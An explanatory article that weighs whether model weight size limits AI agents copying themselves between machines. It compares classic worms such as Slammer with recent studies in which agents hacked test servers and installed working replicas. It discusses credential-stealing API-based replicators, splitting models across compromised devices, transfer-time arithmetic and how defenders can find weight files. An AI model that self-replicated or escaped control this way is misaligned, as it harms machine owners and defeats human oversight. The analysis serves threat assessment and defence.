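# Model weight size as a limit on copying AI agents between machines

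## What a computer worm copies and what an AI agent copies

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without a person's help. Slammer, which spread among database servers worldwide in January 2003, was the fastest worm recorded by then and also one of the smallest. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its length as 376 bytes, which is less than a short paragraph of English takes up.

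An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands and use tools. Researchers have begun to test whether an agent can spread as a worm does, by breaking into a machine and setting up a working copy of itself there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents do this on deliberately vulnerable test servers. The largest model copied, one of Alibaba's Qwen family, was about 119 gigabytes, some 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm.

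All of those bytes have to cross a network and be stored on the destination machine, which suggests that an agent of this kind would spread slowly and attract attention. How true this is depends on what exactly has to be copied, and on whether the old worms were fast because they were small.

### The parts of an agent

A working agent has four parts. The weights are the file of learned numbers that make up the trained model. Each number is a parameter, and the 119 GB Qwen model has about 122 billion of them. The inference server is the program that loads the weights into memory and answers requests to the model. The harness runs the commands in the model's output and feeds the results back to the model, and this loop turns a text generator into an agent. The prompt is the agent's written instructions. Air and colleagues used vLLM, a publicly available inference server, and two open-source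 harnesses, Codex CLI and Qwen Code CLI. In their longest chain of copies, each new replica (a working copy of the agent on another machine) received the original prompt from the replica before it.

These parts differ enormously in size. A prompt is a text file of some kilobytes. A harness is ordinary program code. The 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the code of OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, at about 8,000 files and 4.7 million words. At six to ten bytes a word, that is 30 to 50 megabytes. The inference server is also sizeable, but it is the same public program for everybody, and in the experiments the agent installed it on the new machine after the weights had arrived. The weights are by far the largest part, and they are what people mean when they say that AI agents are too big to spread like worms. At 119 GB, they are more than 2,000 times the size of even the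 upper estimate for OpenClaw's code.

The weights of an open-weight model are also public, so an agent built on one can either carry them along as part of the malware payload or download them again from a public hub, as Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. Air and colleagues saw both. Most of their successful runs copied the files directly from the attacking machine, and a smaller share downloaded them from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, without any suggestion from the researchers. The choice affects where the bytes come from and whose outgoing traffic shows them, but the new machine must receive the same number of bytes either way.

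Reports of AI replication are easy to misread because an agent can install a model other than its own. Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and could not access their own weights in the experiments, so Air and colleagues had them install the Qwen weights instead. The agent in Zhou and Freeman's network test also installed a different model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The agent ran on GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes). GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server and installed a far smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target machine. A terabyte therefore greatly overstates the amount of data moved in that test, while the size of Llama 3.1 8B understates the size of an agent capable of replicating. Success rates from such tests apply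 to the model that did the copying, not to the model it installed.

### Full copies and thin copies

An AI agent can copy itself with or without its model weights. A full copy includes the weights and runs the model on its own machine. A thin copy includes only the harness and the files that hold the agent's instructions and memory, and it sends requests to a model running elsewhere.

The full copy is large, but once transferred it needs nothing from outside, as Air and colleagues stress. It keeps running even if a defender disables the machine it came from.

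A thin copy is far smaller. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another at roughly 50 kilobytes, a normal size for a worm, and everything else can come from the public code repository. The essay estimates that even a full megabyte, which allows for accumulated notes and history, would take about a second to upload on a slow home connection. It also says the total is no more than a millionth of the size of a weights file, which is correct for the model it assumes, with 500 billion parameters filling a terabyte. Compared with the 119 GB Qwen model, the same megabyte would be about one part in 120,000, still too small for the transfer to be an obstacle.

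The thin copy depends on a model that somebody has to run and pay for. Zhou and Freeman treat this as a separate class of threat, the "API-based replicator" (an API is the interface through which programs send requests to a company's model). Such a replicator would steal people's credentials for commercial AI services and run on those, as TechRadar explains in *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. The company providing the service can cancel the account, but Zhou and Freeman think providers can only partly block such agents, because an agent can switch to another provider or, as open models improve, to an open model. They rate the danger well below that of models that copy their own weights, but expect it to arrive sooner.

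Thin copies could also send their requests to a full copy on another compromised machine, so that no company could cut them off. According to Tom's Hardware, Zhou and Freeman note that not every infected machine would need to host a model. With one full copy of the Qwen model for every hundred machines, the average amount of data per machine falls from 119 GB to about 1.2 GB, but all hundred would have to share one machine's computing power. Several weak machines can also each hold part of the weights and run the model together. Zhou and Freeman did this with 15 cheap Android TV boxes and a model of about 25 billion parameters. The 15 boxes count as one full copy. Each receives only part of the file, but together they must still receive all of it.

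### Bits and bytes

File sizes are measured in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. A connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) can move at most 12.5 megabytes (MB) each second. Confusing the two units is a common mistake that makes a transfer time estimate wrong by a factor of eight.

With the addressing information that every internet message needs, the Slammer worm's 376 bytes became a packet of 404 bytes, or 3,232 bits. A connection of 100 million bits per second can carry about 31,000 such packets a second, which is consistent with the "more than 30,000" that Moore and colleagues give for a machine on a 100 Mbit/s connection. Misreading the speed as 100 megabytes per second would give nearly 250,000.

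Real connections send somewhat fewer packets than dividing link speed by packet size predicts. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a slide deck on the same outbreak by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, gives the rate as 28,000 packets a second for a 100 Mbit/s link and 280 for a 1 Mbit/s link (Sapphire was another name for Slammer). The highest rate that Moore and colleagues observed directly was 26,000. Estimates for any transfer should allow for a loss of this order, 10 or 15 per cent.

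At eight bits to the byte, 119 GB is 952 billion bits. Some software counts in steps of 1,024 instead of 1,000 and would display the same file as about 111 GB. This seven per cent difference rarely changes a conclusion, but confusing bits with bytes makes an estimate of transfer time wrong by a factor of eight.

### How fast the small worms spread

Slammer began to infect machines shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software that Microsoft had released a patch for the year before. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues report in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together trying more than 55 million addresses a second. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected over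 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. Monitors recorded 74,856 distinct infected addresses in the first half-hour, but the true number was certainly higher, because faults in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from probing the monitored parts of the network. Many sites began to filter out the worm's packets within the hour, but nearly every vulnerable machine was infected by then.

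The Code Red worm of July 2001 was about 4 kilobytes (KB) long. It infected more than 359,000 machines, several times as many as Slammer, but the number of infected machines took about 37 minutes to double. Nimda, from the same year, was 60 KB long.

| What has to move | Size in bytes | Size in bits | Multiple of Slammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 | about 3,000 | 1 |
| Code Red | about 4,000 | about 32,000 | 11 |
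| Thin copy (an OpenClaw agent's own files) | about 50,000 | about 400,000 | 130 |
| Nimda | about 60,000 | about 480,000 | 160 |
| Full copy (weights of the largest Qwen model tested) | about 119,000,000,000 | about 952,000,000,000 | 316,000,000 |

Slammer was smaller than Code Red and spread faster, but the difference in speed was out of proportion to the difference in size. Code Red was 11 times as long as Slammer and took about 260 times as long to double the number of machines it had infected.

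### Bandwidth and waiting

Both worms looked for victims in the same way, by trying internet addresses at random. They differed in what held each attempt up.

Code Red had to open a connection to a machine before it could send its code. It sent a short request to a random address and waited for a reply. Most random addresses have no machine that will answer, so the wait usually lasted until a timer ran out, and the strand of the program (thread) that sent the request could do nothing else in the meantime. Code Red ran many threads at once to make up for the delay, but an operating system can run only so many before the time spent switching between them and the memory they occupy cancel the gain. Nearly all of its threads spent nearly all of their time waiting. Engineers call such a worm latency-limited, because its speed is limited by latency, the delay before a reply. Weaver and colleagues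 put Code Red's rate at about six attempts a second.

Slammer exploited a flaw in SQL Server that let one packet carry both the attack and the whole worm. The type of packet it used requires no reply, so an infected machine could keep sending without waiting. It ran a small loop that picked an address, sent the packet and picked the next address. Only the capacity of the machine's internet connection limited how fast it could do this, so Slammer was bandwidth-limited. Moore and colleagues estimate that, across the internet, an infected machine averaged about 4,000 attempts a second in the early phase, more than 600 times Code Red's rate.

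Code Red's length had little effect on how fast it spread. Even if it had sent its entire 4 KB with each of its six attempts a second, which it did not, it would have used only about 0.2 Mbit/s, a five-hundredth of a 100 Mbit/s link. Cutting it to Slammer's 376 bytes would not have made it spread faster. Slammer's length did limit its speed, because each attempt carried the whole program and the link was full. If Slammer had been 4 KB long, and a message of that length had still worked in the same way, it would have made roughly a tenth as many attempts. The number of infected machines would then have doubled in about a minute and a half, still some 26 times faster than Code Red at the same length.

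The same reasoning fits in one line. If *A* is the number of possible addresses (about 4.3 billion in the internet's original numbering scheme), *V* the number of vulnerable machines and *s* the number of attempts each infected machine makes per second, then in the early phase

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × *A* / (*s* × *V*)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For Slammer, with 75,000 vulnerable machines, an infected machine needs about 57,000 attempts to hit one of them. At 4,000 attempts a second the formula gives a doubling time of about 10 seconds, against the measured 8.5. For Code Red, with 359,000 machines and six attempts a second, it gives 23 minutes against a measured 37. These are crude estimates, but they land in the right region with only two facts about each worm, and the length of the program is neither of them. Length matters only through *s*, and only if the link is the bottleneck.

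Bandwidth limited Slammer's spread. Its copies soon competed for the same connections, and growth levelled off well before the worm ran out of machines to infect. At its peak of 55 million packets a second, it sent about 22 GB of traffic every second worldwide, enough to take whole sites offline. In a little over five seconds it sent as many bytes as the Qwen weights contain. Nearly all of that traffic went to addresses with nothing to infect.

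### Where the weight of the weights falls

Moore and colleagues argued that an author could make any worm "with a reasonably small payload" limited by bandwidth alone, as Slammer was. Weaver and colleagues explicitly extended this to worms that, like Code Red, have to open a connection first. Neither group had reason in 2003 to specify an upper limit for "reasonably small". A worm of one megabyte, some 2,700 times the length of Slammer, would cross a 100 Mbit/s link in under a tenth of a second, which is negligible next to the minutes that Code Red needed to find its next victim. Worms could therefore grow a good deal without slowing down. A thin copy of an AI agent is well within that size range, but a full copy is far too large.

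Slammer sent its whole 376-byte body to every address it tried, but an agent has no reason to send 119 GB of weights to a machine it has not yet got into. In the runs that Air and colleagues describe, the agent began copying only after it had found the flaw, obtained a login, and checked the target for disk space and for the graphics processors that run large models. A hop is one complete step of spread, from the first attempt on a new machine to a working replica there. The large transfer happens once per successful hop, and failed attempts generate almost no traffic.

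Early in Slammer's spread, an infected machine sent about 57,000 packets of 404 bytes for each new victim, or some 23 MB of traffic. A full copy of the agent, at 119 GB, is about 5,000 times as much per new infection, compared with 300 million times the size of a single packet. The 5,000 figure slightly understates the difference because it leaves out the traffic the agent needs to find its targets. Searching for machines able to run a large model could take a long time, and a full copy has a much smaller *V* in the formula. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines, reachable and weakly defended, is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

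Model weights are hundreds of millions of times larger than the Slammer worm, and they slow spread, but by a much smaller factor. If the slowdown were proportional, Slammer's doubling time of 8.5 seconds would become about 85 years. Zhou and Freeman, who have cheap household devices in mind, expect a doubling time of days. Air and colleagues' longest chain, which used a smaller Qwen model and was given each next target in advance, made three hops between machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The size of the slowdown depends on what share of each hop's time goes into moving the weights.

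## How large the weights are and what space they need

Two numbers determine the size of a weights file: how many parameters the model has, and how many bits store each of them.

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter, commonly 16, 8 or 4. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. One with 1.05 trillion takes up about 1 TB at 8 bits and 525 GB at 4 bits.

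The formula can also give a model's precision from its size. Air and colleagues report 119 GB for the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, or 7.8 bits per parameter, so it must be an 8-bit version. At 16 bits the model would take up 244 GB, more than the 160 GB of memory on the two graphics processors that ran it.

### Real files against the formula

Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, is a good test of the formula because it is available at all three precisions. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the downloads as 2.22 TB at 16 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits. The formula predicts 2.2 TB, 1.1 TB and 550 GB. It is almost exact at 16 bits, but the 4-bit file is 14 per cent larger than predicted.

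The extra bytes come from scale factors and from parameters stored at higher precision. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a 4-bit format stores the parameters in small groups and gives each group a scale, a number that stretches those 16 values to fit the group. FriendliAI describes a version of another model, Inkling-Small, in the same 4-bit format as Ergo, with one scale for every 32 parameters. An 8-bit scale spread over 32 parameters adds a quarter of a bit to each. The Inkling-Small conversion also leaves the more sensitive parts of the model at 16 bits. For Ergo, the scales raise the estimate from 550 to 584 GB, and about 28 billion parameters left at 16 bits would account for the rest. For any 4-bit file, it is reasonable to add 10 to 20 per cent to the formula's result.

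Model pages can understate or overstate a model's size. The description of Amazon's *Ergo* on Hugging Face gives 598 billion parameters, little more than half the true number. The 4-bit file packs two parameters into each byte, and the automatic count apparently treats each byte as one. Unsloth AI's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-GGUF* repository takes up 1.86 TB because it holds the same Qwen model at many precisions, but a machine needs only one of them.

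The table compares the formula with the listed sizes of six open-weight models from 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported the Mistral release at the end of October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The Kimi K3 figure comes from a Hugging Face copy of the repository of its Chinese maker, Moonshot. The two Ornith 1.5 figures come from *Ornith 1.5 397B MXFP4*, by the Hugging Face user truespirit.

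| Model | Parameters | Formula, 16 bits | Formula, 4 bits | Listed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | – |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB | 119 GB (8 bits) |
| Ornith 1.5 397B | 397 billion | 794 GB | 199 GB | about 790 GB (16 bits), 239 GB (4 bits) |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 2 TB | 500 GB | – |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 550 GB | 2.22 TB (16 bits), 1.17 TB (8 bits), 626 GB (4 bits) |
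| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB (4 bits) |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading closed models. The weight files may take up around a terabyte or more, but this is a guess based on the largest open models, which are the closest comparison available.

### Why the whole file has to move

Most of the models in the table are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token (a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long). The "A10B" in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B means about 10 billion of the 122 billion parameters are active for each token.

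An agent cannot take only the active twelfth of the weights, about 10 GB, because the router selects experts again for every token in every layer. According to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*, Ergo has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that is always active. If the router spread its choices evenly, only about 4 per cent of a layer's experts would be unused after 100 tokens, and fewer than one in 10,000 after 300. Real routers spread their choices less evenly. Somebody could remove the experts that a particular kind of work seldom needs, but the result would be a different model whose ability would be unknown until tested.

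File size therefore depends on the total number of parameters, while computation per token depends on the number active. Kimi K3 has 27 parameters for every one active on a token, and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model has 12. This design saves computation but makes the file larger, which is a poor trade-off for a program that has to copy its own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which has no experts and uses all its parameters on every token, does nearly three times as much computation per token as the 122-billion-parameter model, but its file is less than a quarter of the size at equal precision.

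### What lower precision costs

Quantization means storing the weights at lower precision by rounding each parameter to one of a few values. This loses information and may make the model less capable.

Storing the weights at 4 bits lowers scores on standard tests only slightly. Red Hat AI's *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B-NVFP4* compares the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 4-bit version on six benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, science and following instructions. The 4-bit version kept between 98.7 and 100.1 per cent of the original's score on each. The largest drop was on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where the score fell from 92.9 to 91.7, a difference of less than half a problem.

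These results come from the company that produced the 4-bit version, and the tests consist of separate questions. An agent that breaks into a machine and installs itself there has to complete a long series of steps, so small losses can add up. Suppose a task has 300 steps and any failed step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes 74 per cent of such tasks, and one at 99.8 per cent finishes 55 per cent. The example overstates the effect because agents can often recover from mistakes, but near-perfect scores on separate questions still don't show how well a model handles long tasks. Some 4-bit files also come without test results. For example, truespirit had not yet compared the quality of the Ornith conversion with that of the original.

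Developers can also train a model to work at low precision. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, applying the rounding throughout the later stages of training so that the weights adjusted to it. Four bits are evidently enough for a very capable model. The scores on K3's Hugging Face page are for the 4-bit model, which got 67.5 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 59.0 for Claude Opus 4.8, a closed Anthropic model.

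In *Qwen Qwen3.5 122B A10B Q2 K L*, the Hugging Face user bartowski offers a smaller version of the 122-billion-parameter model, at 47.1 GB or 3.1 bits per parameter. Red Hat AI's results don't cover compression this heavy, and quality generally falls faster below 4 bits.

Quantization is largely a one-time saving. Going from 16 to 4 bits shrank Ergo by a factor of 3.5 and Ornith by 3.3. Kimi K3's weights already reflect that saving, and Ergo's default version is already 4-bit. Most of any further large reduction in the files an agent needs will have to come from models that do the same work with fewer parameters.

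### More ability in the same number of bytes

There is good evidence that newer models are getting better at breaking into other machines without getting larger. Air and colleagues tested two generations of a Qwen model, both with 35 billion parameters. The older one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, gained full control of the target in 9 of 25 runs (36 per cent) and never produced a working replica. The newer one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gained control in 25 of 31 runs (81 per cent) and produced a replica in four. The difference in break-ins is too large to be chance, though the difference in replicas could be, given such small samples.

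Qwen3.6-27B produced replicas in 16 of 48 runs (33 per cent), compared with 9 of 47 (19 per cent) for the 122-billion-parameter model of the earlier generation. The difference could be due to chance, but the smaller model did no worse in these runs. Even at 16 bits, its file would be less than half the size of the larger model's, which takes up 119 GB.

Ergo, one of the largest models, scored 74.2 on DeepSWE in Amazon's own tests (Amazon, 2026), about seven points above the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 four months earlier. At 4 bits, Ergo's file is 40 per cent of the size of Kimi K3's. The scores should be compared with caution because different companies reported them, but the two companies' scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agree to within about two points.

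The harness can also make up for some missing parameters. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm around a model that runs on a single graphics processor, because larger models need too much computing power for self-contained malware. The worm spread through most of an isolated test network. They argue that small models reason well enough for this work and mainly lack technical knowledge, which the harness can supply when needed. Facts that an agent can look up do not have to be stored in its weights, which leaves less data to copy.

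The largest files have meanwhile grown. Moonshot's earlier coding model had 1 trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. But an agent that copies itself needs only the smallest model that can do the job. In the experiments, 27 billion parameters were enough against deliberately weak targets, though perhaps no open model of any size is enough yet against well-defended networks. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and the best closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, scored 72.6. The size limit is easing for simple targets, but nobody knows how large a model would have to be for hard ones.

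### Disk and memory on the receiving machine

The new machine needs disk space for the weights and the inference server. The server and its GPU libraries typically take up several gigabytes, which is small compared with a 119 GB weight file but a noticeable addition to a 13.5 GB one.

Memory is the tighter requirement. The processor has to read every active parameter to produce each token. For the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model at 8 bits, that is about 10 GB per token. Reading this from a solid-state disk at 2 GB per second would take five seconds per token, or over 40 minutes for a 500-token reply. The weights therefore have to be in memory, preferably the fast memory of a graphics processor. This includes all the experts, since any of them may be needed for the next token.

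vLLM's installation guide *Qwen3.5 122B A10B* recommends eight H100 processors, with 80 GB of memory each, for the 16-bit version of the model, four for the 8-bit version and a single 80 GB processor for the 4-bit version. At 16 and 8 bits, the recommended memory is more than twice the size of the weights because the model also needs working space for the text it is processing, which can be up to 262,000 tokens long. Air and colleagues ran the 8-bit version on two H100s, half the recommended number. The size of the weights is thus the minimum memory required, and an agent that processes only shorter texts can run with fairly close to that minimum. According to Mint, Ergo needs at least four of NVIDIA's much larger GB300 processors at 4 bits and sixteen processors at 16 bits.

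At 4 bits, the 122-billion-parameter model can run on a desktop computer instead of in a data centre. A user's measurements in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 122B-A10B MoE* show it running at 48 tokens per second on one DGX Spark, a desktop that NVIDIA sells for AI work, and at 39 with 8,000 tokens of text already in memory. Air and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen models, with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters, fall under the 40-billion-parameter limit that the research organisation Epoch AI sets for consumer graphics cards. At 4 bits, 40 billion parameters take up 20 GB.

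Splitting a model over several machines, as Zhou and Freeman did with their 15 television boxes, also splits the memory it needs. At 4 bits per weight, their model would fill 12.5 GB, or roughly 0.8 GB per box. The boxes have to exchange intermediate results over the network for every token, which slows the model down.

A model that needs less memory can run on more machines, but only a small minority of servers on the internet have a suitable graphics processor.

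After the weights arrive, the inference server has to read them from disk into memory. At 2 GB per second, a moderate speed for a solid-state disk, 119 GB takes about one minute. At 200 MB per second, typical of a hard disk, it takes about ten minutes. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB takes 13 minutes at the faster speed and more than two hours at the slower one. The server repeats this whenever it restarts. A slow disk also delays copying, because a disk that can write only 200 MB per second cannot keep up with a network connection faster than 1.6 gigabits per second.

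### A large file of known content

The Slammer worm existed only in the memory of the SQL Server program it had attacked, so a virus scanner that searched the disk found nothing, and restarting the machine removed the worm. A full copy of an AI agent ordinarily keeps its weights on disk, where the inference server can load them again after a restart.

Files of this size are easy to find. Few machines outside AI work hold single files of many gigabytes, and a search by size is quick because it does not have to open the files. Developers usually split a large model into several files, but these are also easy to spot. Kimi K3 comes in 96 files, most of them about 17 GB, with numbered names and a file extension used for model weights.

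The content of an open-weight file is public, so a defender can also identify it with certainty. Hugging Face publishes a hash for each large file, a short fingerprint calculated from all of its bytes. Any exact copy of bartowski's 47.1 GB file, for example, has the hash shown on that file's page. Calculating the hash means reading the whole file, which takes about 24 seconds at 2 GB per second, so it makes sense to search by size first and hash only the files found. A model that somebody has trained further or quantized differently has a different hash, but it is still a very large file in a recognisable format.

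Recognising a model file on a machine does not prove that an agent put it there. People downloaded Red Hat AI's 4-bit version of Qwen alone about 71,000 times in one month, presumably nearly always for ordinary purposes. The machines best able to run a full copy are also the most likely to hold such files legitimately. A defender needs a list of the models that belong on a company's AI servers, but a model file on an office computer, a web server or a television box is suspicious even without one.

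Deleting the weights does not stop a copy that is already running, because the inference server has them in memory, so a defender also has to stop the server. Doing both can also disable copies on other machines. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, infected machines without a graphics processor sent their requests to infected machines that had one. The copies that depend on another machine in this way stop working unless they can reach a different one that runs the model.

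Slammer could return to a cleaned but unpatched machine almost at once, because at its peak one of its packets reached the average address about every 78 seconds. To restore a deleted full copy of the Qwen model, the machine has to receive all 119 GB again.

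## How long the weights take to transfer

The time a transfer takes depends on the size of the file and the speed at which it travels.

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes / usable speed in bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. At 100 Mbit/s, the 119 GB Qwen model takes 9,520 seconds, or about 2 hours 40 minutes.

| Weights | 20 Mbit/s (slow home upload) | 100 Mbit/s (small office line) | 1 Gbit/s (fast fibre, cloud server) | 10 Gbit/s (data centre) |
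|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 GB (27 billion parameters, 4 bits) | 1 h 30 min | 18 min | 1 min 48 s | 11 s |
| 54 GB (27 billion, 16 bits) | 6 h | 1 h 12 min | 7 min | 43 s |
| 119 GB (122 billion, 8 bits) | 13 h 13 min | 2 h 39 min | 16 min | 95 s |
| 1,050 GB (1.05 trillion, 8 bits) | 4.9 days | 23 h 20 min | 2 h 20 min | 14 min |

The sizes in the table differ by a factor of 78 and the speeds by a factor of 500, so connection speed can affect transfer time more than the choice of model does.

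### The slowest part of the path

The usable speed is limited by the slowest part of the path, which can be the sender's upload, the receiver's download, the disk at either end, or something in between, such as a congested link or a cap set by a network administrator.

The sender's upload speed usually limits a transfer between two homes, because most home connections download much faster than they upload. In April 2026, New Zealand households on the Fibre 100 plan averaged 106 Mbit/s down and 25 Mbit/s up, according to the Commerce Commission's *Measuring Broadband New Zealand Report 28* (2026). Copying the 119 GB model from one such home to another would take about 10 hours 35 minutes and leave three-quarters of the receiver's download capacity unused. If the receiving machine fetched the model from a well-connected public library such as Hugging Face instead, it could use its full download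 speed and finish in two and a half hours.

At data-centre network speeds, a hard disk can become the slowest part of the transfer, and the 119 GB model then takes about ten minutes instead of 95 seconds.

Real transfers also fall short of the line's nominal speed, partly because addressing and control information takes up around 6 per cent of ordinary web traffic. For this reason, the Commerce Commission says a gigabit line can show at most about 940 Mbit/s in a test. Some providers set the line slightly faster than advertised to make up for the loss. NBN Co, which runs Australia's national network, does this for downloads but not for uploads on its fixed lines, according to *Households receive consistent broadband speeds on fixed line and wireless plans* (2026), a release from the ACCC, the country's competition regulator.

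Distance can reduce the speed much further. Most file transfers use a protocol called TCP, which limits how much unconfirmed data the sender can have in transit. Once the sender reaches this limit, called the window, it has to wait for the receiver to confirm some of the data before sending more.

highest speed of one connection = window / round-trip time

A single TCP connection with a 4 MB window and a round trip of 150 milliseconds cannot exceed 213 Mbit/s, however fast the lines at both ends are. The Commerce Commission measured about that delay between New Zealand homes and Zoom's servers. With a round trip of 5 milliseconds, the limit would be 6.4 Gbit/s. Lost packets slow TCP transfers further, and the Commission notes that traffic leaving New Zealand is more likely to get lost than traffic within the country. Opening several connections at once recovers some of the speed.

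### Speeds people actually get

An upload speed of 20 Mbit/s is close to the world average for homes. ISPreview (2026) reports an average of 19.9 Mbit/s across 119 countries in the first half of 2026, based on data from the speed-testing service SpeedOf.Me. The US telecommunications regulator, the FCC (2026), uses 20 Mbit/s up and 100 Mbit/s down as a threshold when it counts the services available to homes and businesses.

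Many homes in richer countries now have speeds well above that. The US median for fixed lines was 68 Mbit/s in early 2026, three times the figure four years earlier, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *U.S. dominates global WiFi 7 while adoption grew 4X to 7.2%* (2026). At that speed the 119 GB model takes just under four hours to transfer. Six large British providers ranged from 19 to 70 Mbit/s in Ookla's *UK Broadband Network Performance Report H1 2026* (2026). Some connections are still slower than 20 Mbit/s. The ACCC measured 12.6 Mbit/s in the evening on one Australian fixed-wireless plan, and the transfer would take 21 hours at that speed. Speed test results depend partly on people's Wi-Fi and the package they pay for, as ISPreview points out, so they do not show the fastest speed available at an address.

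Uploads are also getting faster. OpenVault (2026), a company that analyses traffic for broadband providers, reports an average upload speed of 47.3 Mbit/s in the second quarter of 2026, up 34 per cent in a year. If that growth continued, the time to send a given file would fall by about a quarter each year. The average subscriber in OpenVault's data uploads about 58 GB a month, roughly half the size of the 119 GB model.

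Much of the difference comes from the type of line. OpenVault's *1Q26 data shows 87.4% delta as fiber upstream average tops 100 GB* (2026) reports that the upload speeds set by providers averaged 556 Mbit/s for fibre customers and 43 Mbit/s for cable customers. At those speeds, the 119 GB model would take 29 minutes to upload over fibre and more than six hours over cable.

With a spread this wide, dividing the file size by an average speed gives too short an average time. Suppose one home uploads at 10 Mbit/s and another at 90. At their average speed of 50 Mbit/s, 119 GB would take 5 hours 17 minutes, but the two transfers actually take about 26 hours and 3 hours, an average of nearly 15. The same effect appears in the Commerce Commission's figures for a large video game, which it estimated from partial downloads. Households on VDSL, a fast kind of telephone line, averaged 63 Mbit/s and needed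 around three hours, so the game is roughly 85 GB. Households on 4G outside the fibre areas averaged 53 Mbit/s, which would mean about three and a half hours, but their average time was just under five.

The 100 Mbit/s column fits a small office or a good home connection. New Zealand's Fibre 500 plans, sold as 500 Mbit/s down and 100 up, averaged 109 Mbit/s up. Many small machines with graphics processors have connections in this range or faster. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) reports an experiment that ran large models jointly on personal and university servers with connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbit/s.

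A home line sold as gigabit may upload at only half that speed. On Fibre Max, New Zealand's fastest common plan, downloads averaged 877 Mbit/s and uploads 502 Mbit/s. At that upload speed, sending the 119 GB model would take 32 minutes, compared with 16 at a full gigabit per second.

The best evidence for well-connected machines comes from *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). *INTELLECT-2* describes training a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of volunteers' computers around the world. After each round of training, a central cluster sent out the new weights, a 62 GB file, through a network of relay servers. The file took 14 minutes on average to reach all the machines, a rate of about 590 Mbit/s. At that rate, the 119 GB model would take 27 minutes. The participants were willing and used software built for the purpose, so 590 Mbit/s is probably optimistic for machines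 that nobody has prepared.

Inside data centres, 10 Gbit/s is a modest speed. *ServerlessLLM* (2024), a study of how cloud services start up language models, assumes a network that carries 5 GB per second, or 40 Gbit/s. At that speed, Llama 2 70B, a 130 GB model, takes at least 26 seconds to arrive. Loading it into eight graphics processors took another 84 seconds with standard software, so the transfer is no longer the longest part of getting the model running.

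### Shared uploads and new senders

The times in the table are for a single transfer using the whole connection. Simultaneous transfers from one machine share its upload bandwidth. If a machine with a 100 Mbit/s upload connection sends the 119 GB model to three others at once, each transfer gets about 33 Mbit/s, and all three finish after 7 hours 56 minutes. There are then four copies, including the original.

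If the original copy sends the weights to one machine at a time, the first new copy is complete after 2 hours 39 minutes and can start sending over its own connection. If every finished copy does the same and always has another suitable machine ready to receive, the number of copies doubles every 2 hours 39 minutes. After 7 hours 56 minutes there are eight copies, compared with four if only the original sends. This is an upper limit because it leaves out the time needed to find and break into each machine and start the model there.

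Total upload capacity can grow with the number of full copies. Eight copies on separate 100 Mbit/s lines can together send 800 Mbit/s. Full copies on separate lines would compete for bandwidth much less than Slammer's copies did. Copies in the same building would still share one internet line, and if the weights come from a public library, more copies do not increase the library's capacity.

New copies would also upload at different speeds. In OpenVault's data, a copy on an average fibre line can send 13 files in the time a copy on an average cable line sends one. Growth in the number of copies would depend heavily on the few best-connected machines, so an estimate based on the typical connection could be much too low.

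The doubling calculation assumes that a machine must receive the whole file before it sends anything on. In the INTELLECT-2 network, the relays passed on pieces of the file while the rest was still arriving, so each extra stage added little time. Jaghouar and colleagues also had each computer spread its requests over several relays, because the computers would have slowed one another down if they had all chosen the fastest relay, and because several connections together carried more than any single one. An agent like those in the experiments of Air and colleagues gains less from passing on pieces early, because each replica needs its complete model running before it can attack the next machine.

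### Interruptions

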